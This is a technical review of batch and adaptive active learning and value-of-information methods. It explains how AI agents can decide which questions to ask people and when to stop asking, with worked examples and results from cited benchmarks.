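Choosing the examples with the highest scores treats a batch's value as the sum of the values each example would have alone. An informative example and its near-copy get similar scores, so both enter the batch. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) illustrates this with three patients in a medical study. Alice and Bob have very similar characteristics and both score highly, but following up both would reveal little more than following up one, so Alice and Carol may be a better pair.

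*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) instead scores a batch by how much all its labels would jointly reveal about the model's parameters, and builds the batch with the greedy rule. The model treats labels as independent once the parameters are known, so this score is submodular and the 63% guarantee applies. The guarantee covers only the information in the labels as the model estimates it, and does not directly cover the trained model's accuracy. The joint score also takes a lot of computation. With ten possible labels, a batch of ten examples has ten billion combinations. The researchers counted every combination for roughly the first four examples in a batch and used 10,000 random samples after that.

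The first test of BatchBALD used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with three slightly different copies of each image. Choosing the top BALD scores in batches of ten did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still did well. On the ordinary MNIST images, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, compared with 120 and 250 for the top scores. On a harder set of letters and digits, choosing the top scores did no better than choosing at random, but BatchBALD did better. On CINIC-10, a large collection of photographs, BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, compared with 1,330 for the top scores. That is 12% fewer, a much smaller improvement than the test with duplicated images might suggest. Each result is the median of only six runs.

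Later researchers have concentrated on the amount of computation that joint scoring requires, which grows exponentially with batch size if the scoring is exact. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed an approximation that requires less computation for large batches. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, avoid joint scoring altogether with a method called ParBaLS. It draws ten sets of guessed labels from the model's current predictions and keeps a copy of the model for each set. Whenever an example joins the batch, each copy trains on its own guessed label for that example. The method then adds the example with the highest average score across the ten copies. Once the batch is full, people supply the real labels, which replace the guesses.

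Hu and Mussmann also changed the score. They prefer EPIG, which measures how much information a label would give about the model's predictions on the kind of data it will be used on. This is closer to the eventual payoff than information about parameters. They compared methods on 11 datasets of images, text and tables, with three labelling budgets and ten rounds each. The table shows how often each of four methods was the best Bayesian method or statistically tied with the best.

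| Score | Taking the top-scoring examples | Building the batch jointly |
|---|---|---|
| BALD (information about parameters) | 33% | 51% |
| EPIG (information about predictions) | 68% | 99.7% |

Allowing for overlap helped with both scores, but the choice of score also mattered, since simply taking the top EPIG scores did better than building a batch jointly with BALD. The 51% for BatchBALD covers only batches of ten, because with batches of 20 it ran out of time before finishing one round. The datasets may also have put BatchBALD at a disadvantage. In most of them, the model had to pick out one class from all the others, and Kirsch and colleagues had warned that BatchBALD works poorly when the classes in the test data are unbalanced.

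ParBaLS had a smaller advantage over simpler methods. It was best or tied for best in 88% of comparisons, compared with 71% for choosing the examples about which the model was least confident, a rule that doesn't account for overlap. Random choice was best or tied for best in 36%, and CoreSet, which only spreads its choices across the data, in 29%. All these results come from simple classifiers built on fixed, pre-trained models, so they may not carry over to networks that learn their own features from the new labels.

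CoreSet did much better in *BioDCASE* (2026), a competition on labelling animal sounds. It beat the organisers' three other standard methods, including one based on uncertainty, and its average precision over the labelling budget was 0.460, compared with 0.390 for random choice. The different data may explain the contrast. Spreading choices widely is a good way to find many kinds of sound, but it may waste labels when the task is to separate one class from everything else.

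The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports failures of both approaches. In one study, choosing uncertain examples did worse than random choice for much of the run. In another, a method based only on diversity needed as many labels as random choice to reach the same performance. The review also warns that random choice is a noisy benchmark. Its reported performance has differed by as much as 13% between studies that used the same data and settings, so a comparison with a single random run is weak evidence. Researchers also almost never count the extra labels they use to check the model, which makes the savings in labels look larger than they are.

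A batch without duplicates isn't necessarily useful. *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026) describes a method that chooses tests of how materials respond to loads and explicitly rewards variety. Near-duplicates remained limited when the batch size rose from two to four. But a random sample from a large and varied pool will also contain few duplicates, so a method should be tested on whether its choices improve the result more than random ones do.

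Sending questions together may lose little if the method accounts well for overlap between them. Hu and Mussmann also chose 200 labels one at a time, retraining after each. They found that ParBaLS with batches of 20 mostly matched the results of this approach, while taking the top 20 EPIG scores did worse.

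## Choosing questions one at a time

An agent that can read each answer before choosing the next question may need far fewer questions. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program introduced a fault, and a test can show whether the fault is present after any given change. A programmer who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the faulty change in 10 tests, while one who had to choose every test in advance would need 1,023.

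The value of the next question then depends on what the agent will do after each possible answer. Write W(b) for the payoff, net of future costs, that an agent with belief b can expect if it plans perfectly from now on, and c(q) for the cost of question q. Then

W(b) = max{ V(b), max over q of [Σ p(y) W(b_y) − c(q)] }.

The agent either acts now and gets V(b), or pays for a question and continues from its updated belief b_y, which is worth W(b_y). If it can ask each question only once, b must also record which questions remain. The one-step calculation uses V(b_y) in place of W(b_y). The most the agent should pay for q now is Σ p(y) W(b_y) minus the best it could do without q.

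Take the three people who are each right 90% of the time about which version of a document the user wants, with unrelated errors, and suppose each answer costs 2. The agent can work backwards. If the first two people disagree, it is back at even odds, and asking the third raises its payoff from 50 to 90, or 88 after the cost. If they agree, it is 98.8% sure, and a third answer could not change its choice. An agent that has heard one person can therefore expect

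0.82 × 98.8 + 0.18 × 88 − 2 = 94.8

from asking a second, compared with 90 from acting. The second answer is worth about 6.8 before its cost, although its one-step value is 0.

| Plan, at 2 per answer | Chance of sending the right version | Average number of answers | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rule: ask one person | 90% | 1 | 88.0 |
| Ask all three at once | 97.2% | 3 | 91.2 |
| Ask two, and the third only if they disagree | 97.2% | 2.18 | 92.8 |
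| Unlimited people: stop when one version leads by two | 98.8% | 2.44 | 93.9 |

Asking a second person is worthwhile at any price below about 6.1. At the earlier price of 20, one answer is enough and the one-step rule is right.

In the recursion, W(b) is never less than V(b), so if a single answer is worth more than it costs, acting at once cannot be the best plan. An agent that follows the one-step rule and lists all its sources, including free ones, therefore never keeps asking when it should act, but it can stop too soon or ask the wrong question first. To check whether it is stopping too soon, it can compare the cost of the cheapest question with the gain from perfect information, which no plan can exceed. An agent that is 98.8% sure has only 1.2 left to gain, so it can stop without further planning if the cheapest question costs 2.

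### Where exact planning is feasible

A yes-or-no question is either unasked, answered yes or answered no, so ten questions give 59,049 combinations and 20 give about 3.5 billion. There are far fewer if the sources are interchangeable, because then only the numbers of yes and no answers matter. Twenty equally reliable people with unrelated errors give 231 combinations, few enough for an agent to solve the recursion exactly.

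No such shortcut exists in general. Krause and Guestrin proved that finding the best adaptive plan is PP-hard, even when the observations are independent given a single cause. The problem is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true under most assignments of its variables. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can approximate the decision value of a set of observations to within any fixed factor. These are worst-case results, so particular problems may be much easier.

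One easier case is a chain, in which each unknown depends on the others only through its immediate neighbours. Suppose an agent wants to know the temperature in a building at each hour of the day. Once it has a reading for noon, the morning readings give no further information about the afternoon, so it can plan the two halves separately. Krause and Guestrin's algorithm solves short stretches of the day first. For each stretch, it stores the best plan for every pair of readings at the ends and every remaining budget, then joins the stretches. With 24 hours, ten temperature bands and ten readings, this takes roughly 230 million calculations, whereas there are about 21 quadrillion possible sets of readings. The method requires the total payoff to be a sum of separate payoffs for each hour. It also fails if there is a second sensor correlated with the first, because the agent can no longer plan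 the two halves separately, and even choosing a fixed set of readings then becomes intractable in general.

This algorithm finds the best plan, so comparing it with a greedy rule shows how much is lost by looking only one step ahead. On temperature data, the optimal methods reduced uncertainty by several percent more than the greedy rule when the budget covered fewer than about half of the hours. With larger budgets, the greedy rule chose almost the same fixed set of readings as the optimal method. In a second test, the algorithm chose questions for an expert who could mark the edges of certain regions in DNA. After six answers, its classification error was 25% lower than the greedy rule's, even though the two methods scored similarly on the measure they were designed to maximise. That test used only three stretches of DNA, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

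### Pricing questions in groups

When exact planning is impossible, an agent can at least check whether several questions together have a positive net value. In the method of Heckerman and colleagues, the agent first applies the one-step rule and asks the best question if any has a positive net value. If none does, the agent ranks the questions by net value and calculates the net value of asking the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups has a positive net value, the agent asks the top question and repeats the procedure after the answer.

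A group of m yes-or-no tests has 2^m possible sets of results, so pricing a large group directly is slow. Heckerman and colleagues avoid this by using the logarithm of each result's likelihood ratio. If the tests are independent given the truth, these logarithms add up, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many of them is approximately normal. Suppose a test is positive with probability α if a hypothesis is true and β if it is false. If the hypothesis is true, the logarithm has

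mean = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − β)]

variance = α(1 − α) ln²[α(1 − β) / (β(1 − α))].

The method adds the means and variances of all the tests in the group, then uses a normal curve to calculate the probability that the combined evidence will be strong enough for the agent to act. The same calculation, assuming the hypothesis is false, gives the probability of acting wrongly.

In the earlier decision, where acting gains 10 or loses 30, one report that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing. For ten such reports with unrelated errors, the approximation gives a value of 3.62, close to the exact 3.54. For two reports, it gives 0.96 when the exact value is 1.10, so an agent should count the combinations directly when there are only a few reports.

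The method can still stop too soon because it counts the cost of every question in a group, even if the agent may not need to ask them all. After one of the three people has answered, the other two answers are together worth 7.2, so the method stops if each costs more than 3.6. The best plan is to ask another person at any price up to 6.1, because the agent usually needs only one of the two answers. The ranking can also cause the method to miss a useful group. Suppose the two 70% reports cost 0.50 each, and the agent could also ask three irrelevant questions at 0.05 each. The irrelevant questions have the smallest net losses, so they come first in the ranking. The first group that includes both reports therefore also includes all three irrelevant questions. It costs 1.15 and is worth only 1.10, so the agent asks nothing.

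The method also assumes two hypotheses, two actions and only limited dependence between tests. Heckerman and colleagues did not compare it with the one-step rule, and expected the results of a comparison to vary between applications.

### Sampling the same source repeatedly

A noisy source may be worth consulting only if the agent consults it many times. Suppose an agent has a supplier of known quality and is considering a new one. It expects the new supplier to be worth 100 less, with a standard deviation of 100, and the result of each trial order has a random error with a standard deviation of 400. The table gives the value of running a fixed number of trials before choosing a supplier.

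| Number of trials | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 2.51 | 5.92 | 8.33 |
| Average value per trial | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |

The value forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the number of trials. It is almost flat at first, because a few noisy results rarely change the decision, then rises more steeply and finally levels off. At a price of 0.10 per trial, the one-step rule rejects the first trial, although 16 trials would bring a net gain of 0.91. A simple correction is to find the number of trials with the highest average value per trial, here about 16, and compare that average with the price.

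The same curve affects how an agent should divide a fixed budget. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, point out that it is often better to ignore some alternatives completely than to measure them all equally when many look identical. Suppose an agent can run 32 trials on eight new suppliers like the one above. Running four trials of each supplier is worth about 1.5 in total. Running sixteen trials of each of two suppliers is worth about 4.9, even though the agent has no reason to prefer those two.

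### Greedy rules for adaptive plans

The guarantee for the greedy rule in the previous section has an adaptive version. It requires adaptive submodularity, a condition Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause introduced in 2010. A payoff has this property if the expected gain from a question never rises as the agent collects answers, whatever those answers are. Ordinary submodularity requires this only on average over the possible answers. If adaptive submodularity holds and further answers never reduce the expected payoff, the greedy rule achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive plan with the same number of questions.

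Decision value often fails this test. In the example of the three people, the third answer is worth 0 after one person has spoken, but 40 after two have disagreed. Wang and Powell proved that the condition always fails somewhere when an agent takes noisy measurements of several options to find the best one, if its beliefs about the options are independent and normally distributed. Shah and colleagues showed that a source that couldn't change the action by itself never lowers the average value of another source, so such failures are likely where one action is clearly best.

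One solution is to have the greedy rule maximise a different score that does satisfy the condition. EC² (Equivalence Class Edge Cutting) does this when the agent wants to keep asking until it knows which decision is right. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (Chen, Renders and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The agent lists every hypothesis, which is a possible full set of answers, and draws a line between each pair that calls for different decisions. Each line's weight is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An answer rules out some hypotheses and cuts all the lines attached to them. The agent chooses the question that is expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost.

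Suppose one of 64 files states which version the user wants, and the other 63 are blank. Six yes-or-no entries in an index together identify the right file. Opening a file or reading an entry reduces the payoff by 1. Opening a single file is worth 50/64 = 0.78, and reading a single index entry is worth nothing by itself, so the one-step rule guesses the version immediately and earns 50. If each step reduced the payoff by 0.5 instead, the rule would open files one by one until it found the right one, which would take 32.5 files on average. Ranking questions by information gain about the user's choice leads to the same file-by-file search.

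EC² starts with the index because an index entry cuts 0.1875 of the lines' total weight of 0.25, while a file cuts about 0.012 on average. After five entries, two files remain. The agent opens one and, if it is blank, opens the other. This takes 6.5 steps on average and earns 93.5 at a price of 1.

A weakness of the score is that an irrelevant yes-or-no question with equally likely answers also cuts 0.1875, because each answer rules out half of the hypotheses on both sides. The agent should therefore first remove any questions that could not affect the decision, even in combination with others.

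Chen and colleagues give an upper bound on the expected cost of EC² of 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible cost, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. This factor is 10.7 in the 64-file example, so the guarantee is loose even for a small problem. The guarantee also relies on Golovin and Krause's original analysis. Navidi, Kambadur and Nagarajan report in "Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing" (2016) that other researchers found an error in that analysis, and that correcting it left only a bound that grows with the square of the logarithm. Yubing Cui and Viswanath Nagarajan restored a logarithmic bound, with a larger constant, in "Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover" (2022).

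Navidi and colleagues also proposed a greedy rule. It adds a question's expected progress towards the goal to a measure of how well its answer would separate the remaining possibilities, then divides the total by the question's cost. With m possibilities, the cost is at most proportional to log m + log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest step of progress a question can make. No efficient method can improve on this rate of growth unless P = NP. The bound doesn't depend on the probabilities, so it remains useful when some possibilities are extremely unlikely.

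Chen and colleagues tested EC² on data from a call centre for mobile devices, with about 1,100 possible faults and 950 yes-or-no questions about symptoms. There were too many possible sets of answers to list, so they listed the most likely ones until these covered 98% of the probability, and updated the list after each answer. A correct diagnosis scored 1, a wrong one scored −19, and passing the customer to a human scored 0, so the system should make a diagnosis only if it is more than 95% sure. In more than 10,000 simulated cases, EC² needed about 16% fewer questions than the usual alternatives. Choosing questions by their one-step value of information reduced uncertainty more slowly than the other methods, probably because a single answer rarely makes any fault 95% certain, so most questions have no one-step value at the start.

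### Looking further ahead

An agent can also apply the recursion for only two or three questions, treating its beliefs at that point as final. In the 64-file example with a price of 1, looking two steps ahead isn't enough, because an index entry followed by a file is worth 50/32 = 1.56 and costs 2. With three steps, two entries and a file are worth 50/16 = 3.13 and cost 3, so the agent reads the first entry. It then repeats the calculation with 32 files left, where the gain is larger.

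Computation limits how many steps ahead an agent can plan. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 40 combinations of question and answer one step ahead, 1,520 sequences two steps ahead and 54,720 three steps ahead. A language-model agent that needed a separate model call to update its belief for each three-step sequence would make over 50,000 calls before asking its first question. Planning programs such as POMCP and DESPOT reduce the work by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. Chen and colleagues note that these programs need more samples as the number of tests grows, which limits them to short plans and small problems.

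Another option is to plan in advance. In "Deep Adaptive Design" (2021), Adam Foster and colleagues train a neural network on simulated experiments to choose each measurement from the results so far. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network then makes each choice in milliseconds, which suits an agent that will face the same kind of problem many times. It may choose badly if real answers differ from the simulated ones. Because the training rewards information gain, the network may also measure facts that don't affect the decision.

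Zhiyuan Hu and colleagues applied lookahead to language models in "Uncertainty of Thoughts" (2024). The model proposes several questions, simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible answer, and asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. This raised the rate of successful task completion by 38.1% on average compared with simply prompting the model to ask questions. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking more than one step ahead, because a one-step calculation might also have beaten simple prompting. REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' method, both from 2026, don't plan more than one question ahead.

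### When the one-step rule is good enough

The one-step rule can be good for choosing the next question even when it is bad for deciding when to stop. Wang and Powell note that it is the best way to choose measurements when an agent compares two options and has a fixed number of measurements. With a fixed number, the agent can't stop too soon. With more than two options, they found that no method was best in every kind of problem, and that theoretical guarantees were a poor guide to which method would do best in practice.

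Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, prove a much broader result about choosing sources. An agent wants to estimate one number and can consult K sources. Each source reports a weighted sum of that number and K − 1 other unknowns, such as biases, plus normally distributed noise. The agent makes B observations in each period, and the one-step rule picks those that leave the agent least uncertain about the number it wants to estimate. With normal distributions, this uncertainty depends only on how often the agent has consulted each source, not on what they reported, so the agent can plan the whole schedule in advance.

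The one-step schedule goes wrong when sources are useful only in combination. In one example with three sources, the best way to divide five observations is 4, 1 and 0, but the best way to divide six is 3, 2 and 1. An agent that has made the best five observations can't reach the best six by adding one. This problem fades as evidence accumulates. The agent learns mainly about the combination of unknowns that a source measures each time it observes that source, so its beliefs about the combinations gradually become almost independent. Another observation of a source then reduces the value of observing that source again, but has little effect on the value of observing the others.

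Liang and colleagues prove three results from this:

- For almost all sets of weights, the best plan follows the one-step rule after some finite number of periods, whatever the payoff. They give no general limit on how long this takes, so the result is little help to an agent that will ask only five questions.
- The one-step rule is best from the start if B is large enough. When all the sources count equally, 8(R + 1)K^1.5 observations per period are enough, where R is large if the agent begins nearly certain about some combination of what the sources measure. With three sources and R = 1 this comes to 84, although fewer may do.
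- The one-step rule is also best from the start, for any B, if observing one source never changes how the others rank against each other. An example is a direct but biased measurement with several independent biases, each of which has its own source.

If all sources cost the same in a given period, these results let an agent choose its sources one step at a time. They don't cover when to stop, so the agent should still use the full recursion to decide whether another observation is worth its cost.

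### Learning traps

The results of Liang and colleagues also assume that the agent needs every source to learn the number. Liang and Mu (2018) drop this assumption in *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps*. They consider a series of people who each make one observation, publish it and predict the number. Each person cares only about their own prediction, so as a group they behave like one agent following the one-step rule.

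Suppose the number is ω, an unrelated bias is b, and each observation has an independent error with variance 1. There are three sources:

- Source 1 reports ω.
- Source 2 reports 3ω + b.
- Source 3 reports b.

Subtracting source 3's report from source 2's gives 3ω with an error variance of 2. The pair supplies a precision of 9/2 = 4.5, or 2.25 per observation, compared with 1 per observation from source 1. But if the variance of b is above 8, source 2 alone supplies a precision of less than 9/(1 + 8) = 1, and source 3 alone supplies nothing about ω. So the first person consults source 1. This reveals nothing about b, so everyone after them faces the same choice and also consults source 1. If the variance of b is 10, a hundred observations of source 1 add a precision of 100, while fifty of each of the others would have added about 225.

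Whether traps can occur depends on how many sources it takes to learn the number. Suppose there are K unknowns, counting the biases. If every set of sources that is just enough to reveal the number contains K sources, people who look one step ahead end up using the best set from any starting belief, because they learn about all the biases in the process. If a smaller set is enough, they can get stuck on it under some starting beliefs, unless it has a faster substitute that depends on the same unknowns. Here there are two unknowns, and source 1 is enough alone. With randomly chosen weights, a smaller set would almost never be enough, but with real sources it often is, because many are designed to measure the number directly.

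Liang and Mu (2018), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, give the example of research on how sleep loss affects depression. Researchers can measure the hormone cortisol in saliva, while measuring dopamine directly requires invasive procedures. They may therefore keep studying cortisol even if dopamine would be more informative once someone had developed better methods. There is no limit to how many times slower than the best rate learning in such a trap can be. If the number people are trying to learn never changes, they still learn it eventually and the loss in each prediction shrinks towards zero, but the loss can remain large if the number drifts slowly.

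A small change is enough to escape the three-source trap. If b has a variance of 10, one free observation of source 3 reduces that variance to 0.91, and source 2 then supplies a precision of 4.7. An agent that looked two steps ahead would choose to observe source 3 without being given a free observation, because sources 3 and 2 together add 4.7, while two observations of source 1 add only 2. Liang and Mu also suggest rewarding people for predictions based on several observations, so that they have a reason to learn about the bias.

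### Which method to use

The table matches methods to problems. An agent should first check whether perfect information would be worth less than the cheapest question costs. If so, it should act without asking any questions.

| Problem | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| About ten yes-or-no questions, or a larger pool of interchangeable sources | Solve the recursion exactly | Wrong reliabilities or a hidden shared error |
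| Observations in a chain, such as hourly readings | Krause and Guestrin's algorithm | A second chain correlated with the first |
| Repeated samples from one noisy source | Price the number of samples with the highest average value | Wrong estimate of the noise |
| Many independent tests, two hypotheses and two actions | Price groups with the large-sample method | Stopping too soon |
| Hundreds of questions, and a decision that must be nearly certain | EC² | Irrelevant questions |
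| Questions that are useful in pairs or threes | Look two or three steps ahead | Rapidly growing computation |
| The same kind of problem thousands of times | A policy trained in advance | Real answers that differ from the simulation |
| Many normally distributed observations at equal cost, with every source needed | Choose sources by the one-step rule, and decide separately when to stop | Poor early choices |

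The loss from a wrong action affects how much planning is worthwhile. When that loss is large, the agent needs strong evidence before it acts, so a single answer rarely changes its choice and the one-step rule is most likely to stop too soon. The agent should then work out the value of asking at least two or three questions together before it stops asking. When the loss is small, stopping too soon matters less. If the rule stops, better planning could have added at most the value of perfect information minus the price of the cheapest question. In the three-person example at a price of 2, that limit is 10 − 2 = 8 after the first answer, and the best plan gains 4.8 of it. If working out the plan would cost more than 8, the agent should act on the first answer.

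## What an agent should pay for a human answer

An agent that can question a person usually has other sources as well: files to open, tests to run, other models to consult, and a user who may correct its mistakes afterwards. The most it should pay for the person's answer is the answer's conditional value, given everything those sources will report. It can decide whether to ask in four steps:

1. List every source that will report before the decision, or soon enough afterwards for the agent to change course cheaply.
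2. Estimate the expected payoff with those sources alone, then with the person's answer added. The difference is the value of the answer.
3. Subtract the cost of the question, including the person's time, the interruption and any delay.
4. Ask if the result is positive, unless the agent would do better to wait for one of the other sources first.

In the document example, the user's answer is right 90% of the time and a file settles the matter in 60% of cases. Suppose a second AI model also picks the right version 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the user's, and a reviewer will catch half of all wrong versions before they do harm.

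| Sources the agent will have anyway | Payoff without the answer | Payoff with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| File | 80 | 96 | 16 |
| File and second model | 88 | 96 | 8 |
| File, second model and reviewer | 94 | 98 | 4 |

The user is equally reliable in every row, but the value of the user's answer falls by 90%. In the last row, even perfect information would add only 6.

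The order in which an agent consults its sources still matters. If asking a person costs 5, an agent with all three other sources should not ask in advance. If it can read the file first, it should ask whenever the file doesn't have the answer, because the person's answer is then worth 10. An agent that gets better at finding facts for itself should therefore ask people less often, but the answers it still asks for may be worth more on average than before.

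The agent has to include later sources in its calculation, because knowing about them may not be enough. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR, the method that allows for later corrections, they told a competing agent that it could commit to an answer sooner because the user would correct it. The total number of questions and corrections still rose.

Other sources don't always make a human answer less valuable. If only the user knows which version is right, and nobody will catch a mistake, the answer keeps its full value of 40. An answer is worth more when it completes other evidence. For example, the reply "the same version as last time" is more useful to an agent that will also read the log. An agent that applied a standard discount for overlap to every question would undervalue the answer in both cases.

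### The cost of interrupting somebody

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that has several tasks and a person with limited attention. Its objective penalizes each period a task remains unfinished (more for urgent tasks), each search the agent runs itself, each notification to the person, and the time the person takes to answer. If the agent withdraws a question before the person gets to it, only the notification penalty applies for that question.

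Separating the last two charges can change when the agent should ask. Suppose the cost of 20 in the document example consists of 5 for the notification and 15 for the answer. The user is busy for the next hour, and the file will arrive within that hour. The agent can send the question now and withdraw it if the file settles the matter, at an expected cost of 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 11. Waiting for the file first has an expected cost of only 0.4 × 20 = 8, but if the file doesn't settle the matter and the user again takes an hour to reply, the task finishes an hour later. Sending the question now is better if an hour's delay costs more than 7.50.

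*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how often an agent may interrupt, and also measures how demanding and how well justified each request is. Two requests can therefore place different burdens on the user's attention even though each counts as one question. The paper converts this burden into the same units as the payoff, based on how much reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of it. If an agent has already calculated an answer's value, adding the penalty for poorly justified questions would count a low value twice, unless pointless questions annoy people beyond the time they take.

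A limit on interruptions also means that each question an agent asks takes the place of another it could have asked. If the agent can ask two questions and its best two are worth 30 and 16, a third, unrelated question has to be worth more than 16 to replace one of them, even if the person could answer it in a few seconds.

### An agent that prices each question

Dong and colleagues tested their pricing method on four tasks. Two were guessing games, in which the agent had to identify one of 100 animals or diagnose one of 15 diseases. In the third, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online using requests that the researchers had made vague, such as "buy a t-shirt" with no size or colour.

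In the guessing games, the language model proposes five yes-or-no questions at each turn, and the method asks the best one if it is worth its charge. The alternatives are never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. The table compares the method with the best alternative for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The guessing score combines ten animal games and one diagnosis game.

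| Task | Charge per question | Pricing method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 |
| Guessing games | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Dong and colleagues report 18 successes in 20 comparisons, apparently counting small shortfalls like those in the first and last rows as draws. The two clear failures came with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the guessing games, at the highest charges. The method's main advantage is that it needs no tuning, whereas the best alternative changed with the task and the charge.

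A pair of games shows how the stakes affect the number of questions asked. A correct diagnosis earned 10, a correct animal earned 1, and each question subtracted 0.05. In the diagnosis game, a rule of stopping at 90% confidence would have chosen the wrong disease after nine questions, while the pricing method asked four more and changed its diagnosis. In the animal game, the pricing method stopped after eight questions with the right animal, although the model was only 55% confident. The confidence rule would have asked 17 questions.

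Like any one-step calculation, the method leaves out what happens later, including further questions, the results of the agent's own searches and the user's corrections. These tests could show little about how much this omission matters, because in three of the four tasks only the user could supply anything new. In the fourth, the shopping task, the agent could also look for information itself, and the method did no better than the best alternative. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, whether the user can answer at once or has to look something up.

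### Which missing facts are worth asking about

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculated what missing facts were worth and then checked whether agents asked about the right ones. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts, such as a road closure or an unwritten rule. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

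The agent can use a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a given set of conditions. The researchers used one to measure each missing fact. They gave a plan a loss of 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, its loss was the fraction by which it fell short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a fact h is then

Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true}.

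This is the loss the safest plan can still incur if the agent doesn't learn h. The standalone regret is this loss when the agent knows only the records, and the conditional regret is the loss when it also knows all the other missing facts. The table shows three facts from a task in which two vehicles must complete a set of rides over the shortest total distance.

| Missing fact | Standalone regret | Conditional regret |
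|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

According to the records alone, getting vehicle 1 back by 10:00 makes the best plan 35.3% longer. Once the agent takes the other facts into account, the early return adds only 0.7%. The limit on ride times adds nothing at first, because a best plan already keeps to it, but with the other facts in force it makes the best plan 14.1% longer. An agent that ranked its questions by standalone regret would ask about the early return first and have no reason to ask about ride times. An agent that was going to learn the other facts anyway should ask about ride times first and would have little reason to ask about the early return.

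Bad news isn't necessarily worth asking about, because it may not change the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, a higher price for glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the conditional regret is 0. A change in the price of maltose changes the best blend and has a conditional regret of 0.093.

Regret measures the worst case, so an agent can't just subtract the cost of a question from it. The expected value of the answer also depends on how likely the fact is. Suppose the agent knows only the records and assigns probability p to the early return of vehicle 1. If it ignores the possibility, its plan fails with probability p, for an expected loss of p. If it plans for the early return, its plan always works but is 35.3% too long whenever the vehicle has until 11:40, for an expected loss of 0.353(1 − p). The answer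 removes the smaller of these losses, so it is worth 0.01 if p is 1%, 0.10 if p is 10% and 0.18 if p is 50%. Its value peaks at 0.26, when p is about 26%.

A fact's expected value can't exceed the regret in the same state of knowledge, because a plan's average loss can't exceed its worst loss. If the regret is zero, the fact is therefore worth nothing, whatever the probabilities, but a large regret shows only that the fact could matter.

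### What the agents asked

Tang and colleagues added look-alikes to check whether agents recognised the facts that mattered. A look-alike, such as the return time for vehicle 2, has the same form as a relevant fact but is about another object, and both of its regrets are zero. An agent that asked about everything equally would learn the relevant facts and the look-alikes at the same rate. The table gives the results for four models across all 43 tasks, with a language model as the operator. The losses and percentages refer to the first plan, before the agent gets any feedback.

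| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Look-alikes learned | Loss when it must ask | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. Each model ran only once on each task, and the 95% intervals for the two shares overlap for every model, so the evidence that they were more likely to learn relevant facts is weak. On 17 of the larger tasks, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

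The last two columns show that most of the loss came from missing information. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but when it had to ask for them, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions as well as to make plans. Before asking, an agent could suppose that vehicle 1 had to return early, solve the problem again and see whether the best plan changed. If it did the same for vehicle 2, it would find that the question about that vehicle was not worth asking. The agent would still have to think of the possible facts and judge how likely each one was.

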